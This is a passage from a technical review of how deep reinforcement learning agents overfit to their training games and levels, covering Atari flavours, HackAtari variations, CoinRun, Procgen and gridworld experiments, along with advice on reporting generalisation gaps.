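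The agent trained from scratch in theory sets an upper bound, because it trained on the flavour in which it was tested, but this bound can be very weak. Training from scratch in m1d0 gave an average of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Freeway scores can't be negative, so five runs could produce these figures only if one scored more than 20 and the other four scored almost nothing. Rewards are very rare in mode 1, and most of the runs apparently never found enough to learn from. Comparing 0.2 with 4.8 therefore means comparing a failed policy with training that mostly failed too. Only m4d0, where the runs from scratch averaged 29.9 with a standard deviation of 0.7, gives a reliable reference point in Freeway.

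Hero has a similar problem. The agent scored 9,034 in the default flavour, where it reached level 3 and sometimes level 4, but only 82 in mode 1, which starts at level 5. Level 5 adds few new game mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suggested that the agent might be memorising trajectories. This is plausible, but the score doesn't show what the agent did. An agent that walked its old route from level 1 and one that stood still could both have scored about 76, the score from repeating a fixed action.

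Tests during training give better evidence of overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues saved a copy of the network every 500,000 frames and tested it in the other flavours. In Freeway m1d0 and m1d1, scores rose and then fell as training in the default flavour continued. Overfitting looks similar in supervised learning, where the error on held-out examples falls and then rises. The score in m4d0 levelled off, and the other three games showed no clear rise and fall.

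They concluded that the agent first improves in ways that help in every flavour and then refines its policy for one of them. However, the early improvement could be quite crude. A network that has only just learned that crossing the road earns points may press "up" nearly all the time, which scores about 5 points in m1d0. It would lose those points later if it learned to pause for the default flavour's particular traffic. The agent would still have overfitted, but it would have lost a simple habit rather than a general skill at avoiding cars. Recording how often each saved copy pressed "up" would help to distinguish these explanations.

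### Dropout and weight penalties

If overfitting causes these failures, regularisation should reduce them. Farebrother and colleagues combined two standard methods. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen units in the network to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{DQN}}(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

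They set λ to 0.0001 and dropped 5% of the units in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer.

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine new flavours, but most of the gains outside Freeway are uncertain. In Space Invaders m9d0, for example, the score rose from 179 to 290, but the regularised runs had a standard deviation of 258. The gains in Freeway are steadier, but they somewhat overstate the benefit because the regularisation settings were chosen to balance the training score against the scores in two of the test flavours, m1d0 and m4d0.

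The regularised policy also beat training from scratch in m1d0 and m1d1, scoring 5.8 and 4.4. A fixed action earns almost as much, 5.0 and 4.2, so regularisation may mainly have made the agent more likely to press "up". Farebrother and colleagues saw something similar with stronger dropout, where scores went flat and the network seemed to favour certain actions whatever was on the screen. The score of 20.6 in m4d0 is more convincing, since a fixed action earns only 7.5 there.

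Breakout shows why a smaller generalisation gap is not always good news. Without regularisation, the agent scored 72.5 in the default flavour and 43.4 with hidden bricks, a gap of 29.1. With regularisation it scored 34.1 and 31.0, a gap of only 3.1, but it played worse in both. (It may simply have needed longer training, as networks with dropout often do. After 100 million frames its default score was 66.4.)

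### Can the features be reused?

To test the features separately from the policy, Farebrother and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, in which they started from the weights learned in the default flavour and trained for another 50 million frames in the new one. They also tried keeping only the early layers and giving the rest random weights. In the last three columns of this table, the reused weights come from regularised agents.

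| Flavour | Scratch, 50M frames | Scratch, 100M frames | Whole network, unregularised | Whole network | All but the output layer | Convolutional layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Hero m1d0 | 1,425 | 5,027 | 497 | 4,105 | 3,085 | 1,949 |
| Hero m2d0 | 326 | 324 | 93 | 211 | 308 | 455 |
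| Breakout m12d0 | 67.6 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 63.7 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 754 | 980 | 926 | 1,034 | 990 | 998 |

Fine-tuning the whole regularised network beat training from scratch for 50 million frames in eight of the nine flavours. In six, it also beat training from scratch for 100 million frames, which matches the fine-tuned network's total experience. Farebrother and colleagues took this as a sign that regularisation had produced more general features.

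The results for separate layers do not support that reading in Freeway m1d0. Every feature used to compute the action values comes from the layers before the output layer. If good features were responsible for the score of 25.4, keeping all those layers should have preserved much of the benefit, but it gave only 4.9, about the same as starting from scratch. Keeping only the convolutional layers gave 0.7. The big improvement also required the old output layer, which carried the old preference for moving up. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that, for the unregularised network, fine-tuning worked in mode 1 because this preference led the agent to rewards sooner. The features may still have been useful, because with a fresh output layer the chicken would again have rarely crossed the road, and even excellent features are little help to an agent that finds nothing to learn from.

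Space Invaders is a better test of features because rewards are plentiful. Reusing only the convolutional layers raised the score in m1d0 from 754 to 998, about what training from scratch reached with twice as many frames in that flavour. The early layers had evidently learned something still useful when the shields began to move. In Hero m2d0, reusing those layers gave a score of 455, but reusing the whole network gave 211, less than training from scratch, apparently because the later layers reduced performance.

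Farebrother and colleagues let the reused layers change during fine-tuning, so none of these results measures the old features in their original form. Witty and colleagues, by contrast, froze the convolutional layers in their Amidar test.

### Why make a game easier?

An agent may fail in a new flavour of a game because that flavour is harder. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) added variations that make games simpler or leave their difficulty about the same. They argue that if people do at least as well in a variation as in the original, a trained agent's failure there needs an explanation other than difficulty.

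The games' source code is not public, so the group changes the console's working memory instead. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into each turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 alters what the opponent does. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 variations of at least 33.

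Pong gives the clearest example of a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can score well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it. The ball behaves as before and a person should find the game no harder, but the agent can no longer use the opponent's position to predict where the ball is going.

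Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 10 million frames. The agents' Pong score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in the variation, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained in the variation scored 18.1, so PPO could learn it from the same kind of images. Members of the group had earlier found that hiding the opponent also ruined the agents' play. Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

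The same control gave mixed results in other games. In Ms Pacman, the original agents scored 456 in an unfamiliar maze, while agents trained in that maze scored 2,228, which is strong evidence that the original policy depended on its own maze. In Kangaroo, the player climbs past monkeys and falling coconuts to rescue a joey. With both removed, people averaged 12,200 points. The original PPO agents scored zero, but so did PPO agents trained in the variation. Removing the enemies also removed the points for punching them, and agents rarely reach the joey by trial and error. Donkey Kong without its barrels gave the same result. In these two games, a score of zero is little evidence of what the original agent had memorised.

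### Six algorithms and 128 people

The group's larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested more algorithms, six in all. Four were based on Q-learning: DQN, C51 (which predicts a distribution of returns), Munchausen DQN (which adds a bonus to the reward to steady training) and iterated DQN (which learns a chain of successive value functions). The other two were PPO and IMPALA (which has a separate actor and critic and collects its data on many machines in parallel). The agents had trained for 200 million frames in the original games, and each played 30 episodes per variation. The main text mentions 30 variations, but the detailed list contains 32, in 17 games.

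The table gives the results for two of them. The Breakout variation colours the paddle and ball red. The scores are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results), with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Player | Pong | Pong, lazy enemy | Breakout | Breakout, recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] | 123 [85, 178] | 4 [2, 6] |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] | 41 [27, 64] | 2 [1, 3] |
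| Munchausen DQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] | 284 [202, 349] | 15 [11, 19] |
| Iterated DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] | 259 [219, 295] | 8 [7, 10] |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | 391 [366, 409] | 4 [3, 6] |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | 303 [245, 350] | 76 [59, 121] |
| People | −15 [−18, −10] | −12 [−17, −6] | 8 [3, 14] | 10 [4, 19] |

DQN failed in other games too. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving blocks of ice. When the blocks stood still in a line, DQN's score fell from 5,431 [4,411, 6,624] to 198 [43, 461]. In Ms Pacman with a new maze, its score fell from 4,232 [3,632, 4,636] to 602 [500, 718].

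Some variations change how many points are on offer, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the random floor R from each score M before they compare the two versions:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}\rvert}$$

In one variation of Asterix, random play earns 2,063 points, compared with 219 in the original game. DQN's score fell from 10,212 to 3,812, a loss of 63%, or 82% after subtracting the score for random play in each version. In Pong, the same calculation gives a loss of 86% for DQN and 10% for IMPALA.

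To compare the agents with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited participants online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. After practising for 10 to 15 minutes, each person played the original for 15 minutes and then the variation for 15 minutes. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, or about 8.5 per game. Average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms Pacman.

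The results show that people can cope with most of these changes, but people and agents were tested under different conditions. Everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could go on learning during it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. No group played the original twice, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. The intervals for the original and the variation are separate in only six games, although comparing each person's two scores might reveal more differences. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly in them and the researchers expected people to do well, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary small change would make an agent fail.

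The comparison also measures changes in score rather than skill. The participants were beginners who mostly lost at Pong in both versions, and their average of −12 with the lazy enemy is not clearly better than DQN's −15. In Space Invaders with the shields moved three pixels, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, still higher than the participants' 287.

Whether people look more adaptable than agents also depends on the kind of change. In the thesis *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bono (2022) added noise to the rules of a Pac-Man game, so that any move could occasionally put the game in an unrelated state. People did worse than tabular Q-learning and DQN agents, but Bono describes this result as preliminary, and coping with random jumps is different from coping with a new maze.

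### A shortcut or an unfamiliar screen?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts, but a drop in score does not identify a specific cue. As in Amidar, the network may have computed poor action values for an unfamiliar screen.

When the player's boxer was turned red in Boxing, the scores of all six algorithms fell from between 77 and 99 to around zero. People saw a red boxer, but the standard input for these agents is greyscale, so the network received the new colour only as a change in brightness, which may have made the boxer harder to see against the ring. An experimenter could check this by looking at the processed image and training an agent with the new colour.

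Agents trained with different algorithms also fail on different changes. In Amidar, turning the player into a paint roller cut PPO's score from 1,052 to 271, but turning the enemies into pigs did not lower it. Iterated DQN mostly coped with the paint roller, but its score fell from 666 to 70 with the pigs. Freeway has two variations with stationary cars, one of which, judging by its name, stops them at the edge of the screen. C51 and PPO scored 34 and 39 in that variation but only 0 and 8 in the other, while IMPALA scored 11 in the first and 35 in the second. If all the algorithms had learned to rely on the same easy cue in a game, their agents should tend to fail on the same changes. The differences suggest that each network has fitted its own details of the training screens.

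Beylier and colleagues had found that, at some stages of training, DQN lost nearly all its reward in Breakout when the bricks changed colour. The DQN agents in the newer study scored 144 with all the bricks red and 123 in the original game, a difference well within the uncertainty. Evidently, not every trained DQN depends on brick colour.

Pong provides the strongest evidence that the agents use a shortcut. The opponent's programming makes its paddle position a useful cue, and five of the six algorithms failed when freezing the opponent removed that cue. But freezing the opponent also creates combinations of ball and paddle positions that the agents would rarely have met, which could also explain the failures. A more direct test would keep the ball's path fixed, move only the opponent's paddle and check whether the agent's paddle follows it. If it does, the agent is using the shortcut.

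### Agents that lost less

IMPALA is the main exception among the agents that learn from pixels. Blüml and colleagues report that its average stayed above expert-human level in the variations. But the expert scores come from the original games, so a variation that awards more points makes expert level easier to beat. In the Asterix variation with the higher random floor, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. It also lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played.

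Blüml and colleagues suggest that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm, since IMPALA had a more complex network than the others. But the PPO agents used the standard DQN network according to the paper's main text, and an IMPALA-style one according to its appendix. If the appendix is right, PPO failed despite having a network similar to IMPALA's, so something other than architecture must explain the difference, perhaps how IMPALA collects its data.

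*Object-centric agents* receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. All of those in the study learned with PPO, so the results don't establish how Q-learning would use such input. One version receives binary masks, which mark only where the objects are. It scored 96 in Boxing with or without the red boxer, while PPO with ordinary images fell from 99 to −1. In Breakout, it scored 256 with the red paddle and ball, compared with 259 in the original. This robustness comes from the design of the input, which contains no colour.

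Changes in gameplay were still a problem for the mask agents, which scored zero in Freeway with the cars stopped and in Kangaroo without enemies. A mask preserves screen positions, so a network can fit its responses to particular layouts just as it can with pixels. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over object properties, did better, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

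The mask agents' result in Pong is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that agents trained with a shortcut available do not always come to depend on it. Their input still showed the opponent's paddle, so they could have used the shortcut throughout training. Yet when the opponent froze, their score fell only from 19 to 12, whereas the score of PPO with ordinary images fell from 18 to −15.

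## How is the generalisation gap measured on held-out levels?

Recolouring a paddle or removing a game's enemies changes the game in a way that somebody chose, and each change needs its own control for difficulty. Computer-generated levels avoid most of this trouble. The generator starts from a *seed*, a number that determines every random choice in a level, such as where the walls and enemies go. Experimenters train an agent on levels from one list of seeds and then, without further training, test it on levels from other seeds. One generator makes both sets, so the held-out levels are no harder on average than the training levels. They are also new to the agent, because nothing it does during training can change the seed. (In Witty and colleagues' terms, they consist of unreachable states.)

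A full experiment repeats this with training sets of different sizes and plots the average return on training and held-out levels against the number of training levels. An agent trained on only a few levels can fit a separate response to each one, so its training return is high and its held-out return is low. Fitting each level separately becomes harder as the number of levels grows, so the two lines should approach each other.

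*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) estimates the generalisation gap by subtracting the average total reward per episode on the test seeds from the average on the training seeds.

Suppose completing a level earns 10 points and random play completes three levels in ten. Agent A averages 9.5 points on its training levels and 7.5 on held-out levels, a gap of 2. Agent B averages 3.2 and 3.0, a gap of 0.2. Agent B has the smaller gap because it has learned almost nothing that could fail to carry over to new levels.

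### Mazes with meaningless rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to search grid mazes for objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. They used A3C, which trains an actor and a critic on parallel copies of the game and is not a Q-learning method. The mazes came in three difficulties, each with a maximum reward of 2.1 per episode. The training sets had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. During training, a separate copy of the agent played held-out levels without learning from them.

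The best agents reached the maximum training reward with every training set size and maze type, but their rewards on held-out levels varied widely. Held-out rewards rose with the number of training levels and fell with the difficulty of the maze, and agents trained on only ten levels did badly in all three maze types. A perfect training score was therefore of very little use for predicting how an agent would do in a new maze.

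A gap shows that a policy depends on something specific to its training levels, but it doesn't show that the network has memorised individual levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by reversing the sign of each object's reward with probability p in each training level. The level's seed determined the reversals, so the rewards were the same whenever the agent returned to that level. At p = 0.5, an object's type doesn't predict whether its reward is positive or negative. The agent can do well only by remembering which objects are good in each level, and that knowledge doesn't help it in any other level.

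Agents with small training sets came close to the maximum training reward. Even agents trained on 10,000 levels of the hardest type with heavy noise earned clearly more than an untrained agent, whose expected reward is negative. These networks could evidently memorise many levels, since the rewards followed no general rule that they could have learned instead. In the ordinary mazes, however, the same kind of agent did better on new levels as the training set grew, so a network that can memorise levels will not necessarily do so when a general rule is available.

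Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tried random starting positions and sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25, separately and together. This randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting when added to training, or reveal it when added to tests on the training levels. This is probably because, as with the table agent in the three-ball game, neither kind of randomness changes the layout that the agent has memorised.

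Added randomness helped a great deal in another game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of a platform game and either replaced some of their actions with random ones or rewarded them for varying their choices. Both methods improved held-out performance more than dropout, L2 regularisation or masking parts of the image, although these agents trained for longer than most of the others. The two studies are compatible, because randomness can reduce overfitting without preventing it, and no amount of randomness could have produced a general rule in mazes with arbitrary rewards.

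### How many levels are enough?

That platform game was CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues designed to measure generalisation. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, so the score is the percentage of levels completed.

The agents were trained with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply of levels. Each condition had five runs, each with a new training set, to reduce the effect of a set that happened to be unusually easy. One group used the convolutional network from DeepMind's 2015 DQN, and another used the deeper network from IMPALA.

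| Training levels | DQN's network, training | DQN's network, held-out | IMPALA's network, training | IMPALA's network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both kinds of agent completed nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones. Even 100 levels are far more varied than an Atari game that always begins the same way. With 4,000 levels, the agents with DQN's network still had a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for those with the deeper network. The network's design evidently matters a lot, and a more powerful network doesn't always overfit more.

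Cobbe and colleagues found a larger gap in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and needs a memory to explore well. These agents also learned with PPO, using IMPALA's network with an added memory. With 16,000 training mazes, they completed 99.2% of the training mazes and 87.5% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues report that a sizeable gap remained at 20,000 mazes. It disappeared only at 128,000, when the agents completed 99.1% of both training and new mazes.

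A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has many coins scattered across a larger level. With 25,600 training levels, agents scored 12.23 on the training set and 12.21 on held-out levels, so the gap had almost disappeared. But agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 15.9. More levels continued to improve play after the gap had closed, even on the training levels, so an experimenter who looked only at the gap would have stopped adding levels too early. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger set offers a better range of easy and hard levels to learn from.

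### Double DQN from a few starting positions

None of those agents used Q-learning, but Zhang, Ballas and Pineau did test Double DQN on two small control tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot it swings a two-part pendulum up to a certain height. A seed in these tasks determines only the starting position. They trained the agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. Some agents received a few measurements, such as the pole's angle and speed, and others received images.

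In Acrobot, agents given measurements and agents given images both overfitted when trained on few seeds, but about ten seeds were enough for good generalisation. The image-based agent's average test return was −128 after training on one seed, −87 after five and −84 after 100 (returns closer to zero are better). In Cartpole, agents given images clearly overfitted, but agents given measurements did not overfit noticeably. A Q-learning agent can overfit even when only the starting position varies, and images may make this more likely because they contain more irrelevant detail to fit.

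The image-based Cartpole result also shows the need for a random-policy baseline. Agents trained on one seed and agents trained on 100 both had test returns of about 20. Cartpole pays one point per step, and random actions keep the pole up for roughly 20 steps. If the reported returns are total points per episode, the agents did about as well as chance from new starting positions, and adding seeds could have narrowed the gap only by lowering their returns on the training seeds.

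Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also used PPO to train a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. Five seeds were enough for good results with one box. With five boxes, only one of which gave a reward, a gap remained even at 100 seeds. Enough seeds for one task may therefore be far too few for a slightly more complicated one.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tried random rewards in Cartpole, multiplying the reward for each of three ranges of pole angle by a random number between −1 and 1. Double DQN learned the altered rewards with one seed but could not memorise them all with 100. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the mazes provide because, as they point out, any Cartpole agent that finds a positive reward and tries to keep collecting it will also do well at the original task.

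### An agent that heads for the old goal

A score on held-out levels does not show what a failing agent is doing. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) uses a task simple enough to make the agent's mistakes easy to trace. The agent moves around an empty 5 × 5 room, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal square or has made 100 moves. The training set has between 1 and 16 *boards*, each with its own starting square and goal square. The ten test boards have goals on squares that were never goals in training.

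Charniak trained one agent with Q-learning and experience replay and another with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The table gives the percentage of boards completed, averaged over 20 repetitions with new boards.

| Training boards | Q-learning, training | Q-learning, test | REINFORCE, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 93 | 9 | 26 |
| 8 | 78 | 7 | 24 |
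| 16 | 72 | 5 | 28 |

Unlike the agents in CoinRun, the Q-learning agent did no better on the test when trained on more boards. Charniak attributes this to the input, which lists what each square contains. If the goal moves and the agent is on the same square, only the entries for the old and new goal squares change. Because the input is almost the same, the network gives nearly the same action values and the agent goes towards the old goal. After training with several goals, it goes towards whichever most strongly influences the values.

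This is close to a pure case of a memorised route. Charniak did not count how often the agent reached the old goal, but virtually all the test games ended in endless loops, such as moving up from one square and back down from the next. Such loops would be natural around an old goal, because training episodes ended there and the network never learned which move to make from that square. An agent that steps off it is likely to come straight back.

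The Q-learning agent did far worse than chance, since a random walk in an empty room of this size would reach the goal within 100 moves in roughly 80% of games. In a small room with no hazards, consistently preferring the wrong moves is worse than moving at random. Charniak doesn't report a random baseline. REINFORCE is also well below 80%, though it seems much better than Q-learning in the table. Even the Q-learning agent's 72% on 16 training boards is slightly below chance, although its successful games were much shorter than a random walk's.

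Charniak also tried choosing the Q-learning agent's test actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. This greatly improved the test results, but Charniak left the method out of the study because it also caused odd behaviour with no clear explanation. The improvement might be misleading because the floor is high, so an agent that makes more random moves will find the goal more often by accident.

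A full-sized DQN may not fail for the same reason. Charniak's network has no hidden layer. It represents each object by two learned numbers and uses a single matrix of weights to turn the whole board into action values, so it has had almost no chance to learn what a goal on a new square means. Charniak expected that a much larger network with much more training could learn to use the goal's position. The experiment shows how Q-learning can produce a memorised route, but not how often this happens in video games.

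REINFORCE generalised much better when Charniak redrew the board so that the agent was always at the centre. A wall to the agent's left then looked the same wherever the agent stood, so what it learned on one square applied to the others. After training on 16 boards, the agent completed 90% of the test boards. It completed all of them when Charniak also built rotations and reflections into the network. Charniak did not repeat these tests with Q-learning.

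### Q-learning agents in Procgen

The usual benchmark for this kind of test is Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. The seed determines a level's layout, appearance and where objects start. In the standard easy version, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range.

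Most Procgen studies use PPO. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also covers Q-learning methods, including QR-DQN and EDE, a variant of QR-DQN that explores more. EDE improved on QR-DQN in most of the games where Q-learning methods made meaningful progress. In four games (Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner), Q-learning methods still did much worse on held-out levels than policy-gradient methods. The paper attributes this to the long-range planning these games require.

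*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the network's design was part of the problem. DQN's and IMPALA's networks both *flatten* the maps from their convolutional layers into one long list for the fully connected layer. That layer can then easily learn responses to particular screen positions.

Trumpp and colleagues replaced the flattening step with *global average pooling*, which reduces each map c to a single number, the average of its H × W cells:

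$$y_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}x_{c,i,j}$$

With pooling, a pattern contributes equally to the average wherever it appears on the screen. In the version of IMPALA's network used for most tests, pooling turns 64 maps of 8 × 8 cells into 64 numbers instead of 4,096. This cuts the fully connected layer's share of the network's weights from 73% to 4%, and the network's total from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million.

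With PPO, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the largest ordinary one and had 35% fewer weights. In the easy games, pooling raised the held-out score much more than the training score. The biggest gains came in games whose view does not follow the player, where objects can appear almost anywhere on the screen. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters across a fixed background in the game Bigfish, the pooled agent's choices changed less than the ordinary agent's. These results are good evidence that sensitivity to screen position contributes to the gap in PPO agents.

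Trumpp and colleagues then repeated the main comparison with a DQN that had several common improvements, including Double DQN and a simplified form of prioritised replay. It scored far lower than PPO overall, but pooling raised its scores on both training and held-out levels. If dependence on screen position had hurt the DQN only in new levels, pooling should mainly have raised the held-out score. Pooling also removed most of the weights, so it may instead have made the whole network easier to train. They measured sensitivity to shifts only in PPO agents, so they did not show that pooling made the DQN's features less dependent on position.

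Pooling does not remove all information about position, because convolutional layers can detect the edges of the screen from the blank border around the image and pass that information on. Averaging can also discard information an agent may need, such as whether an enemy is on its left. The convolutional layers then have to detect that relation before pooling.

Q-learning methods score low in Procgen, but they don't necessarily have larger generalisation gaps. An agent that has learned less from its training levels will also score lower on new ones, so its scores on both sets are needed to distinguish poor learning from poor generalisation.

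### The same network above and below chance

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap between training and test scores means little unless we also know what a random policy scores on both sets of levels. Keshari measured these random scores for eight Procgen games, and trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others.

PPO's network gives each action a probability. The agent can either *sample* its action, so that an action with a probability of 0.4 is chosen 40% of the time, or always take the most probable action, called the greedy one. The table shows how much this choice affects average returns in two of the games after 8 million training steps and, for Heist, after 25 million as well.

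| Game | Policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | PPO, 8M steps, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Miner | PPO, 8M steps, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Miner | Random floor | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Heist | PPO, 8M steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist | PPO, 8M steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Heist | PPO, 25M steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
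| Heist | PPO, 25M steps, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |
| Heist | Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

On Miner's held-out levels, the same trained networks scored five times the floor with sampled actions and about half the floor with greedy ones. The greedy policy still has the smaller gap, like Agent B in the invented example. But greedy actions did better in the game Fruitbot, where they scored 25.8 on held-out levels and sampled actions scored 22.9.

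Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can get stuck repeating a failing trajectory, whereas one that samples will eventually do something else. Another possible cause is that Procgen has several actions with the same effect, which can split the probability of a good move between them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the best did not help in Miner or Heist, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. Keshari did not test the first directly.

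The results are more worrying in Heist, where an agent earns 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After 8 million steps, the sampled policy's held-out return was 2.88, which means it completed about 29% of held-out levels. Random play completed about 32%. After 25 million steps, the training return had risen from 4.42 to 6.94, but the held-out return was only 3.00. The agents had learned something about their 200 training levels that gave them no measurable advantage in others. Longer training may not fully explain the changes, because the 25-million-step runs also collected data from 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16.

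These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran each of two networks three times in most games. The agents trained for only 8 million steps, compared with the standard 25 million. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen and 1 is the maximum. Agents trained for the standard 25 million steps normally score higher. Better-trained agents might also suffer less from greedy actions. Other agents probably fail to transfer in Heist too, since Keshari notes that the held-out return in Procgen's original results also ended near 2, under slightly different test conditions.

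Training a PPO agent produces a policy that samples its actions, so testing it with greedy actions evaluates a different policy. For a value-based agent such as a DQN, the trained policy is to take the greedy action, so a greedy score below the floor would be a failure of the agent rather than a side effect of the test. Keshari did not train any Q-learning agents, so we can't assume that a DQN would lose as much as PPO did with greedy actions.

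Still, Heist and Miner, where greedy PPO scored below the random floor, are also among the four games in which Q-learning methods did much worse than policy-gradient methods. Perhaps Q-learning agents do badly there partly because they get stuck, as Charniak's did, and not only because they plan poorly. Keshari inspected the test code and found that EDE took random actions 5% of the time, which should break some loops, but perhaps not quickly enough. Testing one trained Q-network on the same levels with several rates of random action, and comparing its scores with the random floor, would help distinguish these explanations.

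Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. In Freeway, for example, repeating a single action does much better. An agent that beats random play has learned something useful, but that may be as simple as moving right.

### What a report of a gap should state

Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, but nine did so by default, without an explicit choice in the test code. Readers often cannot recover such details from a paper, so a report of a generalisation gap should state them.

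- Which levels the agent trained on, which it took its test on, and at what difficulty. The name of a setting is not enough. For Procgen's hard version, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* gives 500 training levels and 200 million steps, while Trumpp and colleagues used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps.
- The seeds for the training runs and for the choice of test levels. When Keshari tested the same trained networks on three different draws of Heist levels, the p-value for a difference between two network designs ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so the draw alone could decide whether the difference looked significant.
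- Which saved copy of the network (the *checkpoint*) took the test, and how the experimenter chose it. Six of the twelve projects reported a running average over recent episodes, which mixes several versions of the policy. Picking the checkpoint with the best held-out return would also turn the test levels into a training aid. A third set of levels avoids this. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, follow this principle with PPO-trained simulated robots, using one set of environments for training, another for adjusting the reward and a third for the test.
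- How the agent chose its actions, including the rate of any random ones. A DQN with a rate of 5% and a fully greedy DQN are different policies.
- The average return on both sets, with the random floor for each. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives a mean test score of 0.40 for its Q-learning method after training on 200 levels. Without the training score, a reader cannot tell how much of the shortfall is a failure to generalise.
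- The uncertainty across separately trained agents. A thousand test episodes from one network give a precise estimate for that network, but they don't show whether another training run would produce the same gap. For Heist at 25 million steps, Keshari's twelve runs give a sampled gap of 3.94, with a 95% interval from 3.61 to 4.30.

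## How does the agent's own data collection limit what it learns?

One explanation for the generalisation gap is that a DQN learns only from states it has visited, and once it plays well it tends to visit the same ones repeatedly. If a crude rule and a general rule agree in all those states, nothing in the training data favours the general one.

### Two rules that fit the same data

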